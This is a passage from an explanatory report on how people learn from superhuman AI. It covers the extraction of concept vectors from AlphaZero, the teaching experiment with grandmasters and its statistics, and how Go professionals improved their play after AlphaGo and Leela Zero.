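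More computing power doesn't produce more of these readers. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) predicts that attention and shared understanding will become the limiting resources. It expects libraries of formal proofs maintained by AI agents to make digestion harder, because they grow faster than anyone can read them. It also asks what it could mean for a community to "know" a result that none of its members has read. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes further and argues that a machine proof isn't mathematics until people have absorbed it.

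If people can't read everything, they need help choosing what to read. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, suggests that papers should mark where a proof divides into parts and state what each part assumes. Readers could then see which parts might be worth strengthening and which they could use in another subject. Naskręcki's guide does roughly this for the Riemann proof, and it let readers concentrate on the one step that required their attention.

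Choosing which proofs to study also means leaving others unstudied. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), tells students that understanding is the goal. He also expects many results of similar significance soon if AI progress continues at its recent pace. Those results would compete for the same readers. On December 1, eleven days after the Riemann proof was released, Cook reported that attention had already moved on to the Extended Riemann Hypothesis.

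## How were new chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero?

Mathematicians who want to understand an AI proof can work through its text, but researchers studying AlphaZero had only its games and the numbers in its network, with no reasons given for its moves. They therefore had to find AlphaZero's ideas before anyone could explain them.

### Reading the games

The obvious way to look for new concepts was to play through AlphaZero's games. DeepMind published ten of them in December 2017. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan then studied more than two thousand others, according to Simon & Schuster's page for their book *Game Changer*.

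*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) groups patterns in AlphaZero's play into themes. AlphaZero often advances the pawn at the edge of the board up to the enemy king and leaves it there. It puts pieces on outposts, squares where enemy pawns can't easily chase them away, and it gives up material for advantages that take a long time to appear. Sadler explains each theme with annotated games, so readers can try the ideas in their own games.

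Chess players already had names for outposts and sacrifices before AlphaZero. Sadler and Regan write that much of AlphaZero's play matches two centuries of human wisdom, and that this lets people learn from it. An idea with no counterpart in that tradition would be much harder to notice, because a reader would see only odd moves scattered across different games.

### Looking for known concepts in the network

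In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined whether human chess concepts could be detected in the network's activations. A position enters the network as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, called its activations.

For this purpose a concept is any function of the position that a programmer can write down. One example gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For each concept and each layer, the researchers looked for weights w and a constant b that make

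w · z + b

as close as possible to the concept's value, where z stands for the activations. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Such a formula is a linear probe. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. Their list of concepts contained the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety, and 116 more that they programmed themselves.

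Many of the probes worked poorly for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, and much better after that. They also worked poorly on the raw positions, so training must have made the information easier for the probes to read. AlphaZero had therefore learned a good deal of what humans know about chess without seeing a human game.

Probing can also qualify what people notice in the games. Sadler, quoted by DeepMind (2018), observed that AlphaZero seems to place less value on material. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluations from piece counts alone, the fitted piece values were close to the usual ones. These findings are compatible because the fitted values are averages over many positions, and sacrifices are exceptions. But someone who had seen only the sacrifices might have concluded that AlphaZero valued the pieces differently in general.

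A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already programmed, and there were signs that the list of programmed concepts was incomplete. Probe accuracy typically stopped rising at about the tenth of twenty layers, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something else. Stockfish's measure of threats matched the network increasingly closely during training, then less closely as AlphaZero got stronger. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring components without using labels, and most of the components from the later layers remained unexplained. They end their paper by asking whether people can go beyond human knowledge and "learn something new".

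### What counts as a concept?

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They write M for the machine's knowledge and H for human knowledge, so their target is M − H. Probes explore the overlap, M ∩ H, and so does reading the games, because readers bring human categories to them.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that the concept helps with some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. To make this testable, the researchers required that one player be able to pass the concept on to another, who then does better at the task.

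They also assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations z, represented by a concept vector v. The number v · z then measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. A probe computes the same kind of weighted sum, but here nobody has to specify beforehand what it should measure.

### From a search to a vector

AlphaZero's search replaces the human labels. From any starting position, it produces a top-rated line of play and others that it rates lower. If an idea explains why the top line was chosen, v · z should be higher along that line than along a rejected one.

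Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected line. The method looks for the vector that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm of v, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Keeping this sum small usually leaves most entries at exactly zero, which helps exclude irrelevant information.

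Suppose the network has only three activations, and both lines are two moves long:

| | After move 1 | After move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred line | (3, 4, 1) | (4, 1, 3) |
| Rejected line | (2, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 2) |

As printed, the conditions have a useless solution. If every entry of v is zero, both sides are always equal and the norm is as small as possible. A working version needs a margin, so let's require the preferred line to score at least 1 more at each depth. Subtracting the rejected activations from the preferred ones gives

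v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 1

v₁ − v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1

The vectors (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 0) both satisfy the two conditions, with norms 3 and 1. Every other vector that satisfies them has a norm greater than 1, because averaging the conditions gives v₁ + ½v₂ + ½v₃ ≥ 1, where the second and third entries contribute only half their size. The method therefore picks (1, 0, 0), so the concept is the first activation.

One comparison can easily be misleading, so the method also uses rejected lines that leave the preferred line later on. Suppose another rejected line shares the first move and then reaches (4, 3, 2). The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 4 for this position and 4 for the preferred one, so it no longer separates them. The new condition is

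−2v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1

Adding this to the first condition gives v₁ + v₃ ≥ 2, so the norm must be at least 2. Only (1, 0, 1) satisfies the conditions with a norm of exactly 2. The extra line shows that the third activation also matters.

The method also accounts for plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, by reversing the inequalities. It ignores pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

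To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the other. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions chose different moves. Whatever explains the different choices is probably something AlphaZero learned late in training.

In one of the paper's examples, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero, playing White, instead moves its queen back to the first row and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

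### Testing the method on known concepts

The researchers checked that the method could find known concepts before looking for new ones. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, they used sets of positions with and without a given concept. The concepts included the presence of certain pieces, terms used by the chess engine Stockfish, particular openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of positions that experts had labelled.

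Schut and colleagues report that the method found high-quality vectors for known concepts from little data. Finding new concepts is harder because, unlike the known ones, they have no labels and must be found in a sequence of moves rather than a single position. The real problem also has far more unknowns than the toy example. Layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, has 16,384 activations, but comparing a ten-move line with a handful of rejected ones gives only a few dozen inequalities. Many vectors satisfy these, and even the sparsest may describe only the position it came from. Schut and colleagues expected this and used two filters to remove the failures.

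### Can another network learn it?

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. The researchers searched for other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They called these positions prototypes and randomly divided them into training and test sets.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. Such a student can play chess but presumably lacks the concept. They then trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on the training prototypes, and measured how often the two agreed on the test prototypes. As a control, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to measure how much a student improves from good training in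 general.

With students chosen in this way, the filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes for a remaining concept, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

Some of this improvement was general, since students who learned from prototypes also did better on random positions than students who learned from random positions. So the prototypes seem to be good exercises overall, perhaps because they come from positions a slightly weaker AlphaZero found difficult. But the students improved faster on the concept they were taught, which is better evidence that the prototypes share something specific.

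### Is it new to humans?

The second filter tests for novelty and is based on a comparison of human and machine games. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and another 17,184 from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them.

In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. For the raw positions, they were nearly equal, at 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games lack, and looked for them in these two layers.

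To score a single vector v, they calculated the main directions in which the activations vary, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ, … for human games and u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ, … for AlphaZero's. Then they rebuilt v as well as possible from the first k directions of each set and compared the errors:

novelty(v) = min ‖v − (β₁u₁ʰ + … + βₖuₖʰ)‖ − min ‖v − (γ₁u₁ᵃ + … + γₖuₖᵃ)‖

The bars measure the size of the error, and each minimum is over all choices of the coefficients β or γ. The score is positive if AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do.

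In the toy example, v = (1, 0, 1). Suppose human games vary mostly along (1, 0, 0) and AlphaZero's mostly along (1, 0, 1). With k = 1, the best human approximation of v is (1, 0, 0), which has an error of 1, while AlphaZero's direction reproduces v exactly, so the novelty score is 1. If the second human direction is (0, 0, 1), the human error also falls to zero at k = 2. The researchers kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried, so they would reject this one.

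This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Of every thousand candidates, 24 were teachable, and 17 or 18 of those also counted as new.

### What the filters can miss

The method finds only concepts that the network encodes linearly. Earlier research gives a fair amount of support to the assumption that networks often encode concepts this way, since linear probes have recovered a wide range of ideas from networks in many fields. The method would miss a concept encoded in a more complicated way, or a plan that depends on several concepts at once. Its list of discoveries is therefore incomplete, but this doesn't cast doubt on the concepts it did find.

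The novelty filter is more doubtful because it measures what appears in grandmasters' games, not what grandmasters know. If every strong player knows how to prevent an idea, it will rarely appear in their games, and the filter could wrongly classify it as new. The comparison also favors AlphaZero's games, since the candidate vectors come from positions in those games. A useful control would be to extract vectors from grandmaster games in the same way and count how many the filter classifies as new.

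Schut and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They note that a complex new concept will usually be related to familiar ones, such as sacrifices, and may be new only in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces. They also say that any description in words will make it sound like something people already know. This is reasonable, but it makes a claim of novelty hard to refute.

The teachability filter shows that a machine can learn the concept, but not that a person can. The student is an earlier version of the teacher with the same design, and it learns by adjusting a huge number of weights. A later study with four grandmasters tested human learning separately, and all four solved a larger share of the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

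### An idea or just calculation?

The method produces a vector and a set of positions, but no description. Schut and colleagues tried to interpret one concept by graphing its connections to human concepts. The graph linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links partly explain the concept, but a player would not know from them what to do.

In one prototype for this concept, White can develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the natural square. The detour matters several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the advanced pawn has weakened Black's king, and White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

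*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* doubts that a player who misses this move lacks a concept. Provoking a weakness is an old idea. Strong players often know the right idea but reject it because they overlook a later move, and AlphaZero calculates better than they do. Schut and colleagues distinguish raw computing power from knowledge and say they are looking for knowledge. But they take their vectors from the results of a search, so the vectors could easily reflect calculation too.

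The teachability filter compares the student and teacher networks' preferred moves without any search, so a student that improves on unseen prototypes must have learned to recognize something in the position. But it may have learned a collection of small patterns with no single idea behind them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what their two main examples of this concept have in common. By the tests used for proofs, a concept like this has been checked but not yet explained.

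### Later work on game-playing networks

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code or network weights, so other researchers have studied networks they can inspect. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues adapted the sparse vectors to a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They had no rejected lines to use, so they compared positions with and without each of six human concepts, such as knight outposts.

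The vectors reached accuracies of 77% to 86% on standard chess, better than two other kinds of probe. In the deeper layers, accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become "alien" as they get closer to choosing a move. They may be right, but the later layers may instead be dropping information they no longer need, and lower accuracy on old concepts doesn't establish that new ones have replaced them. McGrath and colleagues also found that accuracy for many concepts stayed level through AlphaZero's later layers, which doesn't fit the pattern well.

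They also tested the vectors on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorized openings useless. The paper's summary gives a 10–20% drop in accuracy, but its detailed results for the concept vectors show smaller drops, from 4 percentage points for control of the centre to 11 for knight outposts. So these vectors depend partly on familiar positions, but most of what they detect carries over.

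*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines the moves each layer of a chess network would favour, rather than the network's activations. It measures how these moves would change Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, such as mobility, to show what each layer prioritises. Because people wrote those terms, this method again describes the network in human categories.

Much of the newest work uses sparse autoencoders. These small networks learn to convert activations into a long list of features, nearly all zero for any one position, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. They need no labels and produce a dictionary of candidate concepts at once, whereas Schut's method solves a separate problem for each vector. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies sparse methods of this kind to Leela Chess Zero, an open engine inspired by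 DeepMind's AlphaZero paper.

But researchers still tend to judge the features by how well they match human concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) scores its dictionaries against 93 labelled chess concepts. The network it studies, Maia-2, imitates human players of different strengths, so it seems an unlikely place to find ideas that humans lack. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets, and compares the agent's features with concepts such as which shape it selected.

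None of these projects appears to have repeated the search for M − H. A sparse autoencoder trained on a strong engine could supply far more candidate concepts than Schut and colleagues had, including many that match nothing on a human list. Researchers would still need to find out which are useful ideas and what they mean.

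## Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The concepts that passed both filters could improve a weaker network, but nobody knew whether a person could learn them. Schut and colleagues tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who won that title in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world champion in blitz (fast chess).

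### The experiment

Each player worked at home, in three phases:

1. Solve (two hours). The player chose a move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts, and summarized the reasoning.
2. Study (one hour). The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. Solve again (two hours). The player tackled about the same number of new puzzles for the same concepts.

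The puzzles were prototypes, like the positions used to teach the student networks. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after. The players never saw a name or description for a concept, and had to find the common idea from examples. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on one theme, but they can usually say what the theme is.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the reasoning behind it was right. This makes the score a better test of understanding, but someone has to judge the reasoning.

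### How large was the improvement?

All four players did better after the lesson. The 2023 preprint gave percentages, and the 2025 journal version gives the underlying counts. The last column of this table is a separate calculation of how often a player who learned nothing would gain at least this much by chance.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in puzzles | Chance of this by luck |
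|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 | 2% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 | 21% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 | 44% |

For example, suppose player 1 learned nothing and could always have solved exactly five of the 24 puzzles. There are 42,504 ways to pick five puzzles out of 24, and in 792 of them all five are in the second set. That is 1.9%. (The preprint gave player 4's second score as 44%, which is 7 of 16. The journal version has 15 puzzles there but still prints the old gain of 6 percentage points, where 9 would be correct.)

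Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). A gain that large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the group probably improved. But much of the evidence comes from player 1. The other three gained six puzzles between them, which would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

Schut and colleagues also break the results down by concept. Players improved on eight of the 13, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (roughly, how far chance might have moved the average) of 0.12, and they call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The results with the least spread that fit the published figures are five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one, and even these give a standard error of about 0.32. The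 average would still be more than twice its standard error, so the gain may well remain significant, but by a much smaller margin.

The journal version is also more modest than the preprint, whose abstract called the work "an important first milestone" in advancing human knowledge. The journal version describes the results as only a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

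### A concept one player may have learned

One player solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The first set included the bishop detour from the previous section, where White provokes a pawn advance before putting the bishop on its natural square. The player moved the bishop there straight away, which follows ordinary principles because it brings out a piece and helps control the centre.

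In AlphaZero's line, the detour becomes useful four moves later. White's queen captures a pawn in the middle of the board. Black moves a knight that was blocking a bishop, so the bishop now attacks the queen. Most players would rescue the queen, but White captures the knight, lets the bishop take the queen, and then captures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. But the pawn Black advanced earlier has left the black king vulnerable, and White has time to bring out more pieces.

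*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* points out that the detour also has a more ordinary benefit. After the natural move, Black gets a good position by advancing another pawn near the king. The detour makes that advance weaker, so a player could find AlphaZero's move for that reason without seeing the queen sacrifice.

The same player missed a second puzzle for this concept. In it, White makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn from in front of White's own king to gain space and open lines. After studying the solution, the player called the queen move "useful" and explained which squares it protected, but said the plan to push the pawn was "not natural". In other comments, the grandmasters called ideas "clever" and "something new", and said one was hard to spot even after they had seen the answer.

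Two extra puzzles are weak evidence that the player learned this concept. If the player could have solved two of the eight puzzles without learning it, a random draw would put both in the second set 21% of the time. The experiment had 13 concepts, so a few results like this would be unsurprising even if nobody had learned anything. Schut and colleagues only "speculate" that people can learn the concept.

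### A concept the player did not learn

The preprint also describes a concept that a player did not learn, in which AlphaZero prioritizes space over material. Material is the total value of a side's pieces. Space is the room they have to move, which a side usually gains by advancing its pawns.

Grandmasters know both terms and often give up a pawn for other advantages, so the hard part is judging when the exchange is worth it. A missing pawn is obvious at once, but an opponent's lack of room may take many moves to matter. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in this kind of judgement, because human players start with fixed ideas about what is important in a position.

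But the concept that a player did seem to learn includes a pawn offer, which also gives up material for space. The two concepts overlap in human terms, so the different results may be due more to the puzzles or to chance than to the ideas. Schut and colleagues also mention that overthinking may have affected the scores. After an hour of surprising answers, a player might well reject a simple, correct move.

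### What else could explain the gain?

The experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved without the lesson. Practice on a dozen more problems is unlikely to have helped much, since they solve difficult ones for a living. A better alternative explanation is that the lesson taught them what kind of answer to expect. A player who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may start to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one, without learning any particular concept.

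Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas anyway and so are harder to influence in this way. That is plausible, though player 1 initially solved no puzzles, which suggests that the usual search for such ideas wasn't finding the ones in the puzzles.

When the researchers taught networks, they controlled for this by training a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Two other chess studies used similar controls with people. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that shields a more valuable one). Some learners got useful explanations, some got empty ones as a placebo, and some got none, but everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) divided 30 puzzles into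 three blocks and gave each participant one block without help and two with different kinds of written guidance. It rotated the blocks between participants so that every puzzle appeared both with and without help.

Schut and colleagues had little time with the grandmasters and chose to cover many concepts because they couldn't predict which ones people could learn. As a result, only one grandmaster studied each of the 13 concepts. They could easily have improved the study by adding a few puzzles on untaught concepts to both tests. If a player improved just as much on those, the player must have learned something general rather than the specific concepts taught.

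Using different puzzles before and after the lesson is less of a problem than it seems, because the puzzles were divided at random and neither set was systematically easier. The table's last column already allows for the chance that one set happened to be easier. With more players, half could have started with one set and half with the other, which would also have separated the difficulty of the puzzles from the effect of the lesson.

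The definition of a correct answer is harder to defend. Agreeing with AlphaZero is usually a good sign, since it is far stronger than any person. But the researchers did not restrict the puzzles to positions with one clearly best move, so a player could score nothing for a move that was almost as good. Some of the gain could therefore come from imitating AlphaZero's preferences without playing better chess. Measuring how much each answer reduces the chance of winning, as the Go studies do, would be fairer, although it would still rely on an engine's evaluation. Schut and colleagues also note that human opponents make mistakes and get tired, so AlphaZero's choice may not be the most effective one against them.

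All the puzzles are public, so other researchers can rerun the test, but they can't regrade the original answers because Schut and colleagues withhold them for privacy. The experiment ended with the third phase, so it didn't test whether the players remembered the ideas a month later or used them in a tournament.

### Could the players state the concept?

The grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's lines, so they passed the first test of understanding. They could also explain individual moves, as the comment on the queen move shows. But explaining a concept means saying what its puzzles have in common, and there is no sign that any player did this. The researchers wrote the descriptions in the article, and they warn that these descriptions may not capture the concepts' full depth.

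The third phase tested reproducing and applying together, because the players had to find moves in unfamiliar positions without AlphaZero's help. They succeeded in almost half the puzzles, up from a quarter. This is some evidence that they passed the hardest test without passing the second, which would be very odd in mathematics but is less odd in chess, where strong players recognize many patterns they would struggle to describe. But without a description, it is hard to tell whether a player has learned one concept or several smaller patterns, or has just become more willing to play strange moves.

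### AlphaZero's ideas in tournament chess

Top players were learning from AlphaZero's games well before this experiment. In June 2019 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited both AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019), Peter Heine Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts, traces several of Carlsen's ideas to AlphaZero's games and to Sadler and Regan's book about them.

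One of these ideas is the advance of the edge pawn towards the enemy king. Carlsen used it against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger that June, sacrificing a pawn and shutting Black's bishop in the corner next to the king. Nielsen judges that Black was strategically lost despite the extra pawn, although Mamedyarov escaped with a draw. In another game between them two months earlier, Mamedyarov could have pushed an edge pawn in a similar way but didn't. According to Nielsen, neither the commentators nor the players mentioned the possibility afterwards.

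Another idea is to give the king room to move. Sadler and Regan had noticed that AlphaZero seems to give more weight to free squares around its king than conventional engines do. Players normally castle, a special move that brings the king to safety, on the side with better pawn cover. Against Levon Aronian in Zagreb, Carlsen castled on the more open side, where his king had four free squares and Black's had two. White had always castled on the other side in that position. This looks like applying an idea to a new case, but Nielsen stops short of calling the move better than the usual one, and the game was another draw.

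Carlsen also borrowed specific moves. In a tie-break game against Wesley So, he used a pawn sacrifice from one of AlphaZero's training games and drew, which was enough because a draw counted as a win for Black. AlphaZero's operators had forced it into the position where it played the sacrifice. Nielsen explains that AlphaZero rated Black's position poorly and the sacrifice as the best option available. A player can copy such a move from a book without understanding it, so this game is weaker evidence of learning than the one against Aronian.

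A colleague chose these examples, which all come from one player, and the evidence for other players is also mostly anecdotal. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes the growing fondness for edge-pawn advances as anecdotal. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* notes that the advance is old but newer engines rate it more highly. It also describes an opening line that became much more popular from 2019, just as top players began to use neural-network engines widely. Those players prepare their openings with engines, so a new move may reflect the engine's recommendation more than the player's understanding.

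Schut and colleagues cite *AlphaZero Ideas*, a 2022 paper by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, but say only that it raises "preliminary questions" about whether people have adopted AlphaZero's ideas.

A much larger study, *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), compared the quality of more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players with engines' choices. Play improved fairly steadily over four decades, and the neural-network engines made no significant difference to the best players, "at least, not yet". In the introduction, however, the researchers write that these engines brought a marked improvement. That claim may be left over from *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier analysis of 2.8 million decisions in which Bilalić and Vaci did link the engines to better play.

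If the larger analysis is right, Carlsen could still have learned a lot from AlphaZero. The best players have little room to improve as measured by an engine, and a new style can win games by giving opponents unfamiliar problems, even if the average move is no more accurate.

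## What did professional Go players learn after AlphaGo?

The change in how professionals play is much easier to see in Go than in chess, where it is unclear how much the best players learned from neural-network engines. Within a few years of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, Go professionals had dropped openings they had trusted for decades and, judged by an engine, were playing better than at any time since at least 1950. Nobody extracted concepts from the programs for them, so they studied the moves and had to work out the reasons themselves.

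### What changed on the board

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Most games begin in the corners, where surrounding territory takes the fewest stones. Players often put a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges. An opponent can then invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally closer to the corner, and take the corner, but the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

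Teachers used to advise against invading early, because the invasion gives the opponent a wall, which is worth most while the board is still empty. Later versions of AlphaGo invaded early anyway, often in the first few dozen moves. Professionals who studied those games found a reason this worked. The traditional sequence ended with two exchanges that gained the invader a little territory but made the wall solid. AlphaGo left them out, so the wall kept weak points that the invader could attack later. A player who knows this can explain the early invasion and recognize positions where it would be a mistake.

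Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, measured how far such changes went. They took nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and examined the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play first developed. Established corner sequences, called joseki, are supposed to leave both sides equally well off, and generations of professionals had refined them. The five most popular sequences quickly fell out of use after February 2017, when the first public program stronger than the best humans appeared. A sequence that had almost never been played before became the most popular, and its share soon reached 18.7%.

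### Seventy-one years of moves

New fashions aren't always improvements. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for an improvement in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used the engine KataGo and limited themselves to the first 60 moves of each game. They simulated 10,000 game patterns per move, or 58 billion in all, to compare each move with KataGo's own choice. The decision quality of a move, with win rates in percent, is

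100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

Here is an invented example. KataGo gives Black a 54% chance of winning after its own preferred move and 51% after the move Black actually played. The decision quality is 100 − (54 − 51) = 97. If Black had played KataGo's move, the decision quality would have been 100.

The researchers also computed a novelty index, which measures how soon a game departs from every earlier game in the database. The index is 60 minus the number of the first move that makes the sequence new. For example, a game that departs on move 10 would score 50, and one that departs on move 15 would score 45.

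Decision quality stayed almost flat from 1950 to 2016, which Shin and colleagues had not expected. The first ten moves improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse. Perhaps players had found better openings, failed to recognize their value and abandoned them. After 2016 and 2017, decision quality rose sharply. The novelty index rose too, even though it tends to fall over time because each new game has to differ from more earlier games.

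The link between novel moves and good moves also changed. This table gives average decision quality relative to ordinary moves before AI, after adjusting for the player and the move number:

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AI, the move that departed from known play was on average 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was about 0.1 points worse. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that novel moves now contributed more than known ones to better scores. Novel moves did improve more, by 1.1 points compared with 0.6 for other moves, but they were still slightly worse.

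The title's claim that AI improved decisions "by increasing novelty" is harder to defend. Only one of a game's first sixty moves is novel by this definition. That move's extra improvement of about half a point raises the sixty-move average by less than 0.01, while the total rise was about 0.6. Early departures from known games may still be a sign that players had become more willing to question tradition, and Shin and colleagues leave the cause open.

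### Fewer mistakes in the opening

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, looked more closely at the years around the change. They used another engine, Leela Zero, to score the first thirty moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves. They divided the games at February 2017, when an update to a program called Leela gave professionals their first engine that could beat the best of them.

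Before the update, an average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Choi and colleagues also counted errors, which they defined as moves that lowered the player's winning chance by ten points or more. These fell by 33.7%, and the biggest drop in winning chance in each game became 21.9% smaller. Errors were uncommon at this stage throughout the period, with a player making about one in every eight games.

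Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Weaker professionals improved somewhat more than the strongest, who had less room to get better. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players. Choi and colleagues regard Japanese players as less exposed to the programs, citing, among other evidence, that Google searches for AlphaGo were far less common in Japan. But the programs were free everywhere, so this difference may be due more to interest than to access.

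About two-thirds of the younger players' advantage came from the first thirty moves. They gained 0.203 points per move more than older players over those moves and 0.050 more over the first 180, which implies a difference of only about 0.02 from move 31 to move 180. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the greater uncertainty of an empty board, where an engine's judgement helps most. Another, simpler reason is that openings recur, so a player who studies one at home will probably get to use it.

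### Did players need to see the evaluations?

AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 gave professionals new moves to study, but DeepMind did not release the program, so they had to guess what the moves were for. Leela Zero, released on October 25, 2017, could analyse any position. For each candidate move, it showed an estimated chance of winning and a likely continuation. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the gap between the two dates to separate the effect of seeing an AI's moves from the effect of seeing its analysis.

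One study measured how far 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals fell short of Leela Zero's choices. The shortfall hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory. It dropped clearly after Leela Zero's release, but only for each player's first 50 moves or so, and later moves were no better than they had been before AlphaGo.

Shin, Kim and Kim compared players doing military service in South Korea with other players. Male players must serve for 18 to 24 months, mostly on a base, where they have little time for Go and no powerful computer. Only the players outside the military showed sustained improvement after Leela Zero's release. The researchers conclude that people can learn from an AI if they can observe its "reasoning processes" and not merely its actions.

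The comparison makes it likely that access to the programs mattered. But players in the military were also cut off from colleagues, who could have taught them new ideas even if they never used an engine themselves. These players could enter at most one tournament a month, so the estimates for them are noisy and could miss a small improvement.

The evidence does not establish the conclusion about reasoning, because Leela Zero differed from AlphaGo's published games in several ways. Players could see its evaluations, but they could also get immediate feedback on their own games, analyze any position and play against it at any time. Any of these could have caused the improvement. A winning percentage also doesn't explain why a move is good or bad. If it falls from 52% to 47%, the player learns that the move was bad, and the expected continuation may show how an opponent would punish it, but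 the player still has to work out what was wrong with it.

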